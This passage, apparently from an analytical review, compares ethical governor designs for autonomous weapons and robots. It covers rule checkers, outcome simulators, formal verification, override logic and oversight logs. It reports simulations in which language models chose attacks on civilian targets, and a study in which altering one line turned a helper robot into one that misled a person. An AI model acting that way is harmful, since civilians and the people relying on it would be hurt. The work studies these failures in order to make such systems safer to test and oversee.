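Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance in all five models that had a reasoning mode, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest a lightweight version, in which the model must list three important legal constraints before recommending anything. The gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Three of the tested models scored all the plans, including their own, using checklists written by military lawyers. Each agreed with human experts in 85% to 93% of test cases.

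A model's judgment may also get worse during a long operation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, three older models each went through 30 simulated crises of 14 turns, choosing actions from a menu. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use site rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. But the menu clearly labelled targets as a refugee camp or a civilian hospital, and a single prohibition in Arkin's format would have blocked every attack on targets labelled this way.

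Newer models may do better on all these tests, but the results already show that a governor's designers cannot assume a language model that does well on an exam will notice the relevant fact in an unfamiliar scene.

### What happens when the governor is unsure?

Arkin's governor holds fire if it is not certain enough of the target's identity. It has no explicit response to doubt about the surroundings, because the blackboard either contains an assertion or does not. If the sensors cannot tell whether a building is a hospital, no assertion about a hospital appears, and the prohibition evaluates to false, just as it would if the sensors had identified the building as a warehouse.

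A designer could add a third value, "unknown", and let the drone fire only when every prohibition is known to be false. This would be safer, but the drone would fire much less often. If each of 10 prohibitions were independently unknown 5% of the time, at least one would be unknown in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Commanders would be tempted to switch off some of the prohibitions.

The ethical layer on the Nao robot has the opposite default. It intervenes only if its options differ enough in score, and otherwise leaves the controller alone. That works when the options are equally good. But a hazard that is missing from the internal model cannot lower any option's score, so the layer treats the situation as safe and lets the robot carry on. This may be acceptable if the planned action is delivering a package, but not if it is firing a missile, so an armed version would need Arkin's default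 instead.

A simulating governor with a memory can compare its forecasts with what people then do, which gives it a warning sign that rule-checking lacks. If the supposed farmers have gone neither to the field nor to the house, its model of them is wrong, and it could hold fire until its forecasts improve. This check would miss some errors, since patients lying still in a supermarket do not contradict any forecast.

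Vanderelst and Winfield also planned, but did not build, a way for the layer to request new options for the particular problem if none of the existing ones were good enough. For example, if opening a door would hit someone, the robot might warn that person first. On a drone, this feature could lead to a warning shot into an empty field or a request for a human decision, neither of which Arkin's governor can generate.

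Holding fire is a good default for a drone above a country road, where the usual result is that a target gets away. It is much worse for a gun defending a ship, because waiting a few seconds to resolve doubt about an incoming missile can get the crew killed. If Winfield's rescue robot did nothing, the person fell into the hole.

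## Which design can be checked before use and held to account afterwards?

Winfield's group ran 33 trials in which robot A had two stand-ins to rescue, and counted the falls. The results show how the robot behaved in those trials, but it may behave differently in the next one. An army choosing a governor would also want to know what the governor can never do, and investigators of a bad strike would want to know why it permitted the shot.

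### Trying every case

Engineers can sometimes use model checking to determine what a program can never do. They write a property in formal logic, such as "the robot never drives into the hole". The model checker runs the program, and wherever events could go more than one way, it follows one branch to the end, backs up and follows the next. If no branch violates the property, the property holds in every case the model contains. If one does, the checker outputs the sequence of events that led to the violation. The method works only when the number of cases is finite and small enough to check.

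In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) replaced the e-puck arena with a 5 by 5 grid that had a hole in the centre, because a real robot can stand in infinitely many places. They also rewrote the consequence engine in Java, the language their checker could handle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole.

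The rewritten engine first keeps only the actions that are least harmful to the humans, then narrows these to the ones least harmful to the robot, and finally picks whichever brings the robot closest to its goal. Because of this order, no benefit to the robot can outweigh a harm to a human. The software that drove the real e-pucks used a weighted sum of scores instead, so the proofs apply to a closely related program rather than to that software itself.

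The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person in danger. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker statement about each person: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the person never falls in.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell into the hole, but human 2 did with a probability of 0.71875. The robot could not detect danger until somebody had moved, so it always began by going to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its way to human 2. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it did not account for the need to stay within reach of human 2. The weaker statement remained true because it covers only people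 the robot can reach.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That allows 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if all the others did too.

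Dennis and colleagues also proved the rest of the order, including that the robot would fall into the hole rather than bump into someone. But they consider this rigidity a weakness of the engine, because a robot might reasonably avoid its own destruction by coming too close to a person. Verification checks software against its specification, so it does not detect a bad specification.

### Dropping the single score

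In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the simulator but changed how the robot uses its results. The earlier ethical layer on the Nao robot had turned each prediction into a single decimal score. Bremner and colleagues dropped the score partly because people find it hard to work out from a total why one action was chosen over another. A model checker also has to try every value that the program might receive, and a decimal score has far too many possible values.

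In the new version, the simulator reports several measurements for each option, including how far the human and the robot would end up from danger and how far the robot would be from its ordered destination. Explicit rules based on Asimov's laws then compare the options in pairs. The rules prefer the option that is safer for the human. If both options keep the human beyond a set distance from the danger, the rules compare obedience to the order, and then the robot's own safety. The checker no longer needs the distances, only whether one option is better, the other is better, or they count as equal on each measurement.

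Bremner and colleagues also built a way to generate new options, which Vanderelst and Winfield had planned. If every option from the controller would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human.

A repeat of the four earlier experiments on Asimov's ranking used two Nao robots, one standing in for the human. The other robot again behaved as the ranking required. In the rescue, it could go to either of two objects in the arena or to one of three interception points. Going to either object or the last interception point would have let the stand-in come within 1.5 metres of the danger. The other two points were risky for the robot, so under the rules it chose the less risky one. It misjudged the walking times and approached from the side, but it replanned about once a second and still arrived in time.

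A fifth experiment added a rule that favours points where the robot would arrive early and wait, while the human is still far from danger, and this produced a better interception. Bremner and colleagues report only one run of each experiment, which they describe as representative, so there is no success rate to compare with the e-puck's.

They then used model checking to prove three properties of the decision rules:

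- The robot chooses an option that puts the human in significant danger only if the alternative is worse for the human.
- It chooses an option further from its ordered destination only if the alternative puts the human in more danger.
- It chooses an option more dangerous to itself only if the alternative is worse for the human or for obedience.

| Options compared | Extra assumptions | Time for each property | States checked |
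|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43 to 52 seconds | 1,192 |
| 3 | None | Abandoned after a week | – |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 64 to 76 hours | 1,708,076 |

A robot that never chose anything would satisfy all three properties, because each applies only once the robot has chosen. Bremner and colleagues therefore also checked that the rules always select an option. This check failed at first because the checker included impossible comparisons, in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3 and option 3 beats option 1. The proof succeeded once they assumed that such cycles never occur, which is a safe assumption about distances. They suggest that a monitor on the working robot could detect any violation of the assumptions.

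Adding one option multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the extra assumptions. Bremner and colleagues consider three options enough because the planner generates three, but the robot compared five in the rescue. The result probably extends to five, since the rules compare options in pairs, but the checker did not verify this. A drone that chose among hundreds of weapons, release points and times would need a different method of proof.

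### True theorems and false beliefs

Bremner and colleagues write that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts "for the right reasons". By reasons they mean statements stored in the robot's memory, and their proof shows that the robot's choice follows from those statements. This is a much narrower meaning than Purves and colleagues had in mind when they objected that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

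Engineers could prove that a drone never fires at anyone it believes has surrendered. But if its camera missed a man's raised hands, the drone could shoot him and the proof would still hold. A governor that simulates outcomes needs accurate forecasts as well as accurate beliefs about the present. A proof that it always picks the attack with the least predicted harm would not protect a bus that the simulation had left out.

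Only testing can cover these gaps, and a simulated test can overstate how well a simulating governor works. If the test software and the governor's internal model both assume that people walk in straight lines, the governor's forecasts will look excellent even if real people don't walk that way. The corridor robot did better in simulation than in reality, even though its internal model was nearly perfect.

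Akay and colleagues suggest testing an autonomous weapon by running its digital twin, a software copy, through many generated situations. But they assume in their example that target recognition can already be trusted, so the test would miss the misidentifications that cause most collateral damage incidents.

### Are rules easier to verify?

Arkin's prohibitions are very easy to verify. In his formula, one true prohibition makes the whole expression false, so a reader can confirm without a computer that nothing else on the blackboard could permit the shot. With 20 predicates there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which an ordinary laptop can test quickly.

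Only part of the governor has this advantage. The collateral damage estimator searches through release positions and predicts the damage from each, so it is as hard to verify as a small simulating governor. The evidence generator also needs testing to check whether it marks "near a hospital" as true when the drone is near a hospital.

Software can also search a set of rules for structural faults. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, describe a method that turns rules into a network and traces which conclusions feed into which conditions. Their case study is medical, but an armed governor could have the same four kinds of fault:

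| Fault | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Incompleteness | A rule protects dams, but no test ever produces the assertion "target is near a dam" |
| Inconsistency | From the same facts, one rule concludes that a lorry is an ambulance and another that it is not |
| Circularity | A house counts as military because fighters are inside, and the people inside count as fighters because the house is military |
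| Redundancy | Two rules protect the same hospital, and staff later correct only one of them |

Such a search would find the useless rule about dams but not the missing rule about a supermarket full of dialysis patients, because no existing rule refers to one. It would still be more evaluation than most projects have. Dyoub and Lisi write that most work on machine ethics includes no evaluation or only an informal one, and that very little of it includes a formal proof.

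### A limit from mathematics

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that engineering cannot produce a machine that always acts morally. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past installs new software on a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The robot has the complete source code, and one of the two choices is clearly right, but no program can make the right choice in every such case.

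Their proof relies on Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Englert and colleagues show that a robot that always judged the switch software correctly could be used to build H. In their military version, a drone must decide before attacking whether the software driving a convoy of cars is malicious.

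The theorem has little bearing on either governor, although its mathematics is correct. It concerns a machine that must judge every possible program, whereas a governor judges trucks and people. A governor's designers also choose its code, and they can keep to simple forms, such as Arkin's, that a computer can check completely.

Even the drone above the convoy could avoid the worse mistake, which is attacking a harmless convoy. It could test possible inputs one by one on a copy of the software and attack only if one caused a crash. It would then have to let some malicious convoys go when time ran out. Arkin's governor makes a similar trade-off when it holds fire for lack of certainty. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

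Their practical advice is more useful for comparing governors. They would prefer that nobody build lethal autonomous weapons, but if anyone does, they think the manufacturer should have to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. This avoids the halting problem, because checking a finished proof is mechanical even when no general method exists for finding one. They also worry that a government could use their theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable exception.

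### One changed line

A proof covers only the version of the software that engineers checked. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that even a small change can be harmful. Two Nao robots played a version of the shell game, in which one spot on the floor earned a reward and another a penalty. One robot stood in for a human, and only the other, the helper, knew which spot was which. The helper predicted where the stand-in was heading and pointed to the correct spot if the stand-in was about to make a mistake.

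Vanderelst and Winfield then altered one line of the evaluation rule. With one alteration, the helper ignored the stand-in and took the reward for itself. With another, it steered the stand-in towards the penalty. The rest of the code could stay the same, because a robot can use the same predictions to help someone or to harm them. They considered making robots confirm their rules with a secure server before they can operate, but doubted this would deter determined designers or hackers. They concluded that preventing misuse requires regulation and law.

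Arkin's design requires two-key permission to edit the laws of war stored in long-term memory, so no single person can delete the ban on attacking hospitals. This protects against a mistake or a rogue technician, but not against an army whose officers agree on the change. Someone could also weaken the ban without changing its wording, by shortening the distance that counts as "near" a hospital, which would expose more hospitals to attack.

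Designers could put the same lock on a simulating governor's evaluation rule, so the lock doesn't favour either design. But a corrupted governor would be more dangerous if it could propose actions as well as block them, because it could propose harmful actions that the controller never suggested. Arkin's damage estimator carries some of this risk, because it selects the weapon and the release position.

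### Signing for the mission

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, reply that people can accept responsibility explicitly beforehand. Their "responsibility advisor" takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

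1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which the system verifies.
2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor displays each obligation to use force, along with related real cases, and the operator accepts the obligations one at a time.
4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, which the operator must also accept.
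5. The operator types their name to take final responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter pose as a new user. One mission was based on the funeral in Afghanistan, and the other on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents planting a bomb and was then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions in both missions. This shows that the display worked, but later experiments would have to test whether it makes operators more likely to obey the law.

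The signature is useful because it identifies someone to question, but it doesn't give that person much control. An operator who accepts an order to attack convoys cannot know that the perception software will mistake a wedding procession for a convoy. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code, and some of them may be better placed to prevent such a mistake.

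An operator would know less about what they were authorizing with a simulating governor. A person can understand and refuse an order such as "Attack small convoys inside this area", but a formula that awards 1 point for each soldier and subtracts 8 for a damaged grave doesn't reveal which attacks will follow. An advisor for this design would need to show the operator a range of sample scenes and the governor's decision in each.

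The advisor also manages overrides. An operator can stop an attack immediately and alone. Firing against the governor's verdict requires two people, ideally the operator and a superior, who must first read and acknowledge each rule they are about to break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it might be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing.

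They define the result of an override with an "exclusive or", which reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

If a programmer implemented this table literally, an override meant to stop an attack could later allow it. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator switches the override on to stop it. The drone then detects a hospital, and the governor changes its verdict to "do not fire". Because the override is still on, it reverses the new verdict and the drone can fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software records why the override is on. Separate switches for "stop" and "fire anyway" would be safer. A model checker would find the fault almost immediately, so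 it is worth using one even on a table with four rows.

### What the recorder keeps

Bremner and colleagues' robot carries an "ethical black box", which Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed by analogy with an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores timestamped records of the positions of the robots and objects, the robot's options, the measurements for each option, the robot's beliefs and the rule that produced the decision. An investigator can use these records to work out why the robot went to one interception point rather than another.

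The record of the reasoning in Arkin's governor could be very short, with just the assertions on the blackboard, the active rules and the verdict. But if the blackboard described a farmer as a combatant, the record would show only that the governor followed its rules. Investigators would need the original images and the value of λ to find out why the software misclassified him.

A simulating governor's record would be longer than a rule-checking governor's, because it should include a forecast for every option, but investigators could compare the forecast for the chosen attack with what happened. If the governor predicted no civilian deaths and six people died, they would know that something was wrong with the internal model or its inputs. They could not check the forecasts for rejected options this way.

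The armed force that fired the weapon would probably hold the log and might not want to release it. Englert and colleagues recommend that each machine sign its log entries with a secret digital key built into its hardware, so that anyone can read the log and detect later changes. An army could still withhold the whole log. Armies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since an enemy who learned the exact thresholds could use them to avoid attack. Giving an independent inspector access to the log could be a compromise.

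### Legal reviews and military benchmarks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their conclusions. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

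A lawyer reviewing Arkin's governor could read the permanent prohibitions and compare them with the treaties. But the rules of engagement change with each mission, so a review before purchase could not cover them, and somebody would have to check each new set. For a simulating governor, the lawyer could read the evaluation rule but would depend on engineers for evidence of where and under what conditions the forecasts are accurate. If the governor used a learned world model, retraining it could change the weapon's behaviour without altering the evaluation rule, so a sensible policy would treat retraining as a reason for a new review.

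A standard test would help reviewers of either design. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to develop one through its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations in December 2024. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, gives the programme's length as 24 months, so it should be finishing about now. DARPA's official page, *ASIMOV*, describes these aims but reports no results.

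One benchmark that seems to have come out of the programme is public. Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working on ASIMOV with two of the contractors, CoVar and Kitware. Researchers from Duality, Kitware and several other organisations then published a test framework, which *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The framework breaks down five principles (that a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things a computer can measure in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

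Each measurement has a difficulty from 0 to 100. Conditions such as rain, fog, altitude and light are rated separately, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty, which is a cautious way to award credit. If a drone finds a vehicle from 6,000 metres in thick fog and heavy rain, but at noon, when the light is best, the example table gives the trial a difficulty of only 10.

The framework treats failure less cautiously. Diller and colleagues give an example with three measurements, of difficulty 30, 80 and 50. In one run, the system passes all three and scores 30, the lowest, with 100% confidence. In the next, it fails the easiest one. The framework drops the failed measurement and takes the lower of the other two, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67%. Averaging the two runs gives a score of 40 with about 83% confidence. Anyone who looked only at the score would think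 the failure had improved the system. Averaging can also hide a grave failure among many small successes, whereas a military lawyer would want to know about even a single attack on a hospital.

Much of what the framework calls ethical difficulty is difficulty in seeing the object. Its easiest scenarios place the object in an open field on a clear day, and its hardest place it somewhere cluttered in the rain. The framework can also vary the density of bystanders, which is closer to an ethical problem. Diller and colleagues demonstrated it on a small drone that searches for things like mobile radars and reports them. The drone does not attack, so the demonstration did not test how a governor decides whether to allow an attack.

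The framework would still be useful for testing governors, because it can replace the drone's vision with perfect information from the simulator. If a governor approved a bad attack when using the drone's cameras but blocked the same attack when given perfect information, the fault would lie in perception. If it approved the attack both times, engineers would have to look for the fault in the rules, the internal model or the evaluation rule.

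Numbers alone may also not be enough to decide whether to deploy a system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes five qualitative criteria for AI in combat systems, including whether the data and the system's users are ready. Tests also need to cover more than one decision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* simulated whole crises because single-decision tests cannot detect risks that emerge over time, such as the rise in expected civilian deaths per strike in the later turns of the simulations.

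## Do combined designs keep the strengths or the weaknesses?

Arkin's prototype is a hybrid governor, meaning that it uses both encoded rules and predicted outcomes. It checks its prohibitions, then searches for the least damaging attack. Later designers have combined rules and predictions in other ways, nearly always for machines without weapons. Their systems differ mainly in which component acts first and which takes priority when the two conflict.

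### Rules first, then the best permitted option

Removing forbidden options first leaves more computing time to simulate the rest. Winfield's e-puck could simulate 30 actions for 10 seconds each. If rules had eliminated 20 of those actions, it could have simulated the other 10 for 30 seconds each. *Bounded Morality* (2026), a mathematical account of how much computing moral decisions require, describes the same benefit. It also describes how rules can eventually leave no permitted plan, because fewer plans qualify the longer a plan has to satisfy every rule. Arkin's drone avoids this problem because it can always hold fire.

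Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, describe a more elaborate governor that also applies rules first. GRACE wraps an existing AI agent in three parts:

- a moral module, which uses logic to work out what types of action are permissible;
- a decision-making module, which contains the original agent and picks the specific action that best serves its task;
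- a guard, which blocks that action if it does not belong to a permitted type.

A "moral advisor", such as a supervisor or a committee, can correct the system after a mistake. The advisor has to give a reason, which the moral module turns into a new rule.

The running example is a chatbot therapist. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The moral module has a rule to protect private data, and the patient's location is private, so the chatbot does nothing. The advisor replies that it should have reported the danger, and the module adds a duty to report, which outranks privacy. In the next version, the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene. The module has a rule to follow patients' wishes, but nobody has ranked that rule against the duty to report. It passes both options to the decision-making module, which chooses between them, possibly by considering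 which is better for its own task.

Both steps would be worrying on an armed drone. The advisor's correction comes after the mistake, which may already have killed someone. If two rules conflicted and neither outranked the other, the controller, which is designed to pursue the mission, would make the choice. A weapon would need a safer default for these conflicts, such as holding fire or asking a person.

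The guard is more worth copying. In the chatbot example, it can block a call reporting the danger if the number dialed is not an emergency number. A drone's guard could similarly check that the coordinates sent to the launcher match the target approved under the rules. Jahn and colleagues have not yet measured how much GRACE slows an agent down or hurts its performance.

### Forecasts first, then rules

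Bremner and colleagues' robot works in the opposite order, simulating its options and then applying explicit rules to the results. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* proposes a general version in which several "evidential reasoners", each suited to one kind of fact, send their results to a single arbiter that applies the rules. On a drone, one reasoner could simulate the blast while another checked for gestures of surrender. Engineers could also verify the arbiter separately from the reasoners.

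The rules can come from more than one moral theory. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues built a planner that predicts each plan's possible outcomes, then checks whether a critic could fairly complain about them. A complaint counts if, according to some moral theory, another plan led to a better outcome and also had better prospects beforehand. The planner picks the plan with the lowest complaint score, which weights each complaint by its probability.

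Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each 10-minute period, and his next delivery is 200 minutes away. Carla's risk without hers is 10% per period.

| Theories and their ranking | Chosen plan | Complaint score |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life, equal | Steal the insulin | 0.109 |
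| Hal's life first, then Carla's | Steal the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's life first, then Hal's | Wait at home | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal the insulin | 0.237 |

Ranking Carla first leaves Hal to almost certain death so that she faces no added risk. The complaint score is then 0 only because this ranking excludes any complaint on Hal's behalf. Every row has the same forecasts, so a better simulator would not settle whether Hal should steal.

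Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to "stakeholders", meaning a system's owners, its regulators or the people it affects. The people affected by a weapon would include civilians near its targets, and armies are unlikely to consult them about the ranking.

### Rules that a graver harm can override

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues let an uncrewed civilian aircraft break a rule when every alternative seems worse. The aircraft normally obeys the Rules of the Air, the traffic code for pilots. If no lawful plan works, it requests others from a planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The aircraft then picks the plan whose worst possible violation is the least serious. In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming, so the uncrewed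 aircraft breaks the rule and turns left.

In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Turning left might damage the aircraft and some runway lights, turning right might hit a member of staff, and going straight on might hit a crewed aircraft. The concerns are ranked from 1, for damaging the aircraft itself, to 4, for hitting the crewed aircraft, and it turns left.

The program listing printed for this scenario has the four ranks in reverse order. Under the paper's definition, an aircraft with those ranks would have driven straight at the crewed one. This is probably a mistake in the listing, since Dennis and colleagues report a left turn. But Nallur warned that a typing error could reverse a robot's priorities in much this way. Model checking would not necessarily catch such an error.

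The ranking also ignores probability and severity. A slight risk of hitting a person counts as worse than the certain loss of every light on the runway. If two situations overlap, the aircraft may be unable to rank a concern from one against a concern from the other. Dennis and colleagues assumed that this would not happen and that the aircraft would fly only in civilian settings.

The second assumption matters most for weapons. The Rules of the Air exist largely to prevent collisions, so breaking one to avoid a collision serves its purpose. But the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for a greater good. If a forecast could override that ban, a false forecast of a massacre could lead the drone to attack a school.

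Overrides in favour of restraint are much safer. Suppose that when the child walks up to the truck, the missile is already in the air and the only empty ground within reach lies outside the mission's boundary. The boundary is only an order, so a governor could reasonably let the predicted death override it and steer the missile to the empty ground.

### A learned score beside the rules

In the neuro-symbolic governor that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut designed for a robot arm in 2026, the neural network is a small language model trained on everyday moral judgments. It reads a description of a task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unethical. The governor then calculates a risk score:

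*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

*U* is the network's uncertainty, and *V* is the variance of its two probabilities, *p* and 1 − *p*. If *R* reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The formula is meant to make the governor more cautious when the network's output is uncertain, but it has little effect. With only two probabilities, *V* is largest when *U* is smallest, so the two terms nearly cancel. Together they always add between 0.05 and 0.1, so the score depends mostly on *p*. The only explicit logic in the published algorithm is the comparison with the threshold, which could not catch the network's mistakes.

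The network missed 419 of the 1,285 unethical descriptions, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. During training, its error rose on new examples but fell on the training examples, a sign that it was memorising them.

A drone could still use a learned score if a high score could block an attack but a low score could not override a prohibition. The score could then stop an attack that every written rule allows, such as one on a closed supermarket that looks unusually busy.

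### Keeping count of violations

*Mechanical Conscience* turns rules into penalties and adds up violations over time. Its filter takes the controller's proposed action *u*₀ and looks for an action *u* that minimises:

‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + *η*Ψ(*u*)

The first term is the squared size of the correction. Ψ is the weighted sum of all rule violations, and *η* sets how strongly the filter corrects them. The filter thus reduces violations while changing the controller's plan as little as possible.

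A filter that minimises a total penalty can leave a violation in place. Suppose a drone proposes to drop a bomb 10 metres inside a protected zone. Each metre inside the zone adds a penalty of 10, and moving the aim point *x* metres towards the edge adds *x*², so the total is *x*² + 10(10 − *x*). This is 100 if the filter does nothing, 100 if it moves the aim point all the way to the edge, and 75, the minimum, if it moves it halfway. The filter therefore allows a strike 5 metres inside the zone, whereas Arkin's governor would block it. The filter would move the aim point to the edge only if the penalty were at least 20 per metre.

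The running total, which the paper calls "mechanical guilt", is more useful, because a supervisor could see from it that a drone had committed the same small violation 50 times. But it counts only violations, so 100 attacks that each stay just within the limit on civilian deaths add nothing to it unless someone writes a rule about the whole campaign. The formula can also give later violations less weight, which seems backwards for a monitor meant to detect when a drone is getting worse.

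*Mechanical Conscience* does include rules about groups. In a simulated test, four robots crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. They came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps without the filter, 17.9% when each robot followed only its own rules, and 2.4% when the filter also covered pairs of robots and the whole group. With this wider filter, the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Armed drones could have the same problem if two of them each made a proportionate attack on the same street, but the two attacks together killed more civilians than any commander would have accepted.

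### Five rescuers, 1,000 emergencies

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested agents that have both kinds of reasoning. The US Office of Naval Research supported the work, but the agents are unarmed and rescue people in a simulation. Each scenario is a 20 by 20 grid with five victims, a safe haven and five hazard zones, each 4 by 4 squares. A user assigns the agent one victim. Every victim has a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle can carry two people.

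The five agents share the same planning software but may depart from the assigned task for different reasons:

- The amoral agent goes straight to the assigned victim and ignores everything else.
- The utilitarian agent also picks up victims within five squares if this raises its score.
- The deontic agent rescues only the assigned victim and refuses to enter hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent makes extra rescues and avoids hazard zones.
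- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes an extra rescue only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

The agents that make extra rescues score each predicted state. They add 100 for each person rescued and 50 for each person aboard, then subtract 100 for each death and also subtract the time taken and the exposure to hazards.

Each agent ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios twice. In one condition, entering a hazard square broke a rule and took six time units instead of one. In the other, it broke the rule but cost no extra time. These are the results without the time penalty:

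| Agent | Share of assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | 0.633 |
| Deontic | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.811 |

The combined agent did worse at its assigned task than either of the agents whose methods it combined, and it seems to have inherited both of their weaknesses. Avoiding hazards alone reduced the completion rate from 1.000 to 0.811, and making extra rescues alone reduced it from 1.000 to 0.633. If the two losses were independent, an agent that did both would complete 0.811 × 0.633 = 0.513 of its assigned rescues, which is close to the combined agent's actual rate of 0.507.

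The loss from avoiding hazards probably comes from victims inside the hazard zones. Each zone covers 16 of the 400 squares, or 4%, so the probability that a random square lies outside all five is 0.96⁵, or about 0.815, which is almost exactly the deontic agent's success rate. The agent seems to have rescued nearly everyone it could reach without breaking the rule and let the others die.

The loss from extra rescues comes partly from a short forecast. Picking up someone five squares away adds 50 points and subtracts about 5 for time. The forecast ends at that pickup, so if the assigned victim dies later because of the delay, the death does not affect the decision. A longer forecast would include the death, but saving one person would still fully offset losing another because the score gives the assigned victim no special priority.

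The dutiful agent has an explicit check for this, which restored the completion rate to 0.811. The added duty also improved outcomes in this experiment. The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.540 people per scenario, against 1.361 for the combined agent, and neither agent ever entered a hazard zone.

The time penalty changed some of the rankings. The amoral agent completed only 72.6% of its assigned rescues, because its short cuts through hazards used up time. The deontic agent completed 81.3% and the dutiful agent 81.2%. The utilitarian agent did worst of the five, so the combined agent did worse than both of the agents it combined only without the penalty. The penalty also made obeying the rule appear to help the mission, since the forbidden route was often the slow one. That may not hold for an armed drone, because the prohibited attack may be the quickest way to destroy the target.

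The main lesson for weapons is that armies should test the complete governor, not just the rules and the optimiser separately, and should include scenarios in which the two favour different actions. Two parts that each work as intended can produce a machine that abandons its task about half the time, and the remedy here was a condition that neither part contained.

The percentages may not hold in other settings, because they depend on the size of the grid, the deadline and the number of hazard zones, and because the simulation has no enemy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also point out that designers would need to write new rules for each new domain.

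Most importantly, a rescue robot that stops for a stranger may save a life, but an armed drone that stops to attack something it noticed on the way has chosen its own target. This is another reason to let a drone depart from its orders only to hold fire or to warn someone. The drone must also drop its commitment to the assigned target if the people there surrender. The dutiful agent's design has the right structure for this because its commitment limits the extra rescues it may make but never permits it to break a rule.

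### Which part prevails?

If both parts of a hybrid governor can only block shots, either one can stop a shot and the parts need no ranking. They can conflict when one part can recommend an action. Suppose the simulator predicts that a mortar crew beside a cemetery will shell a village within a minute and recommends a strike, but the rule checker blocks it because of the cemetery. Arkin's algorithm would put the prohibition first, while Kolker's planner would follow whatever ranking it had.

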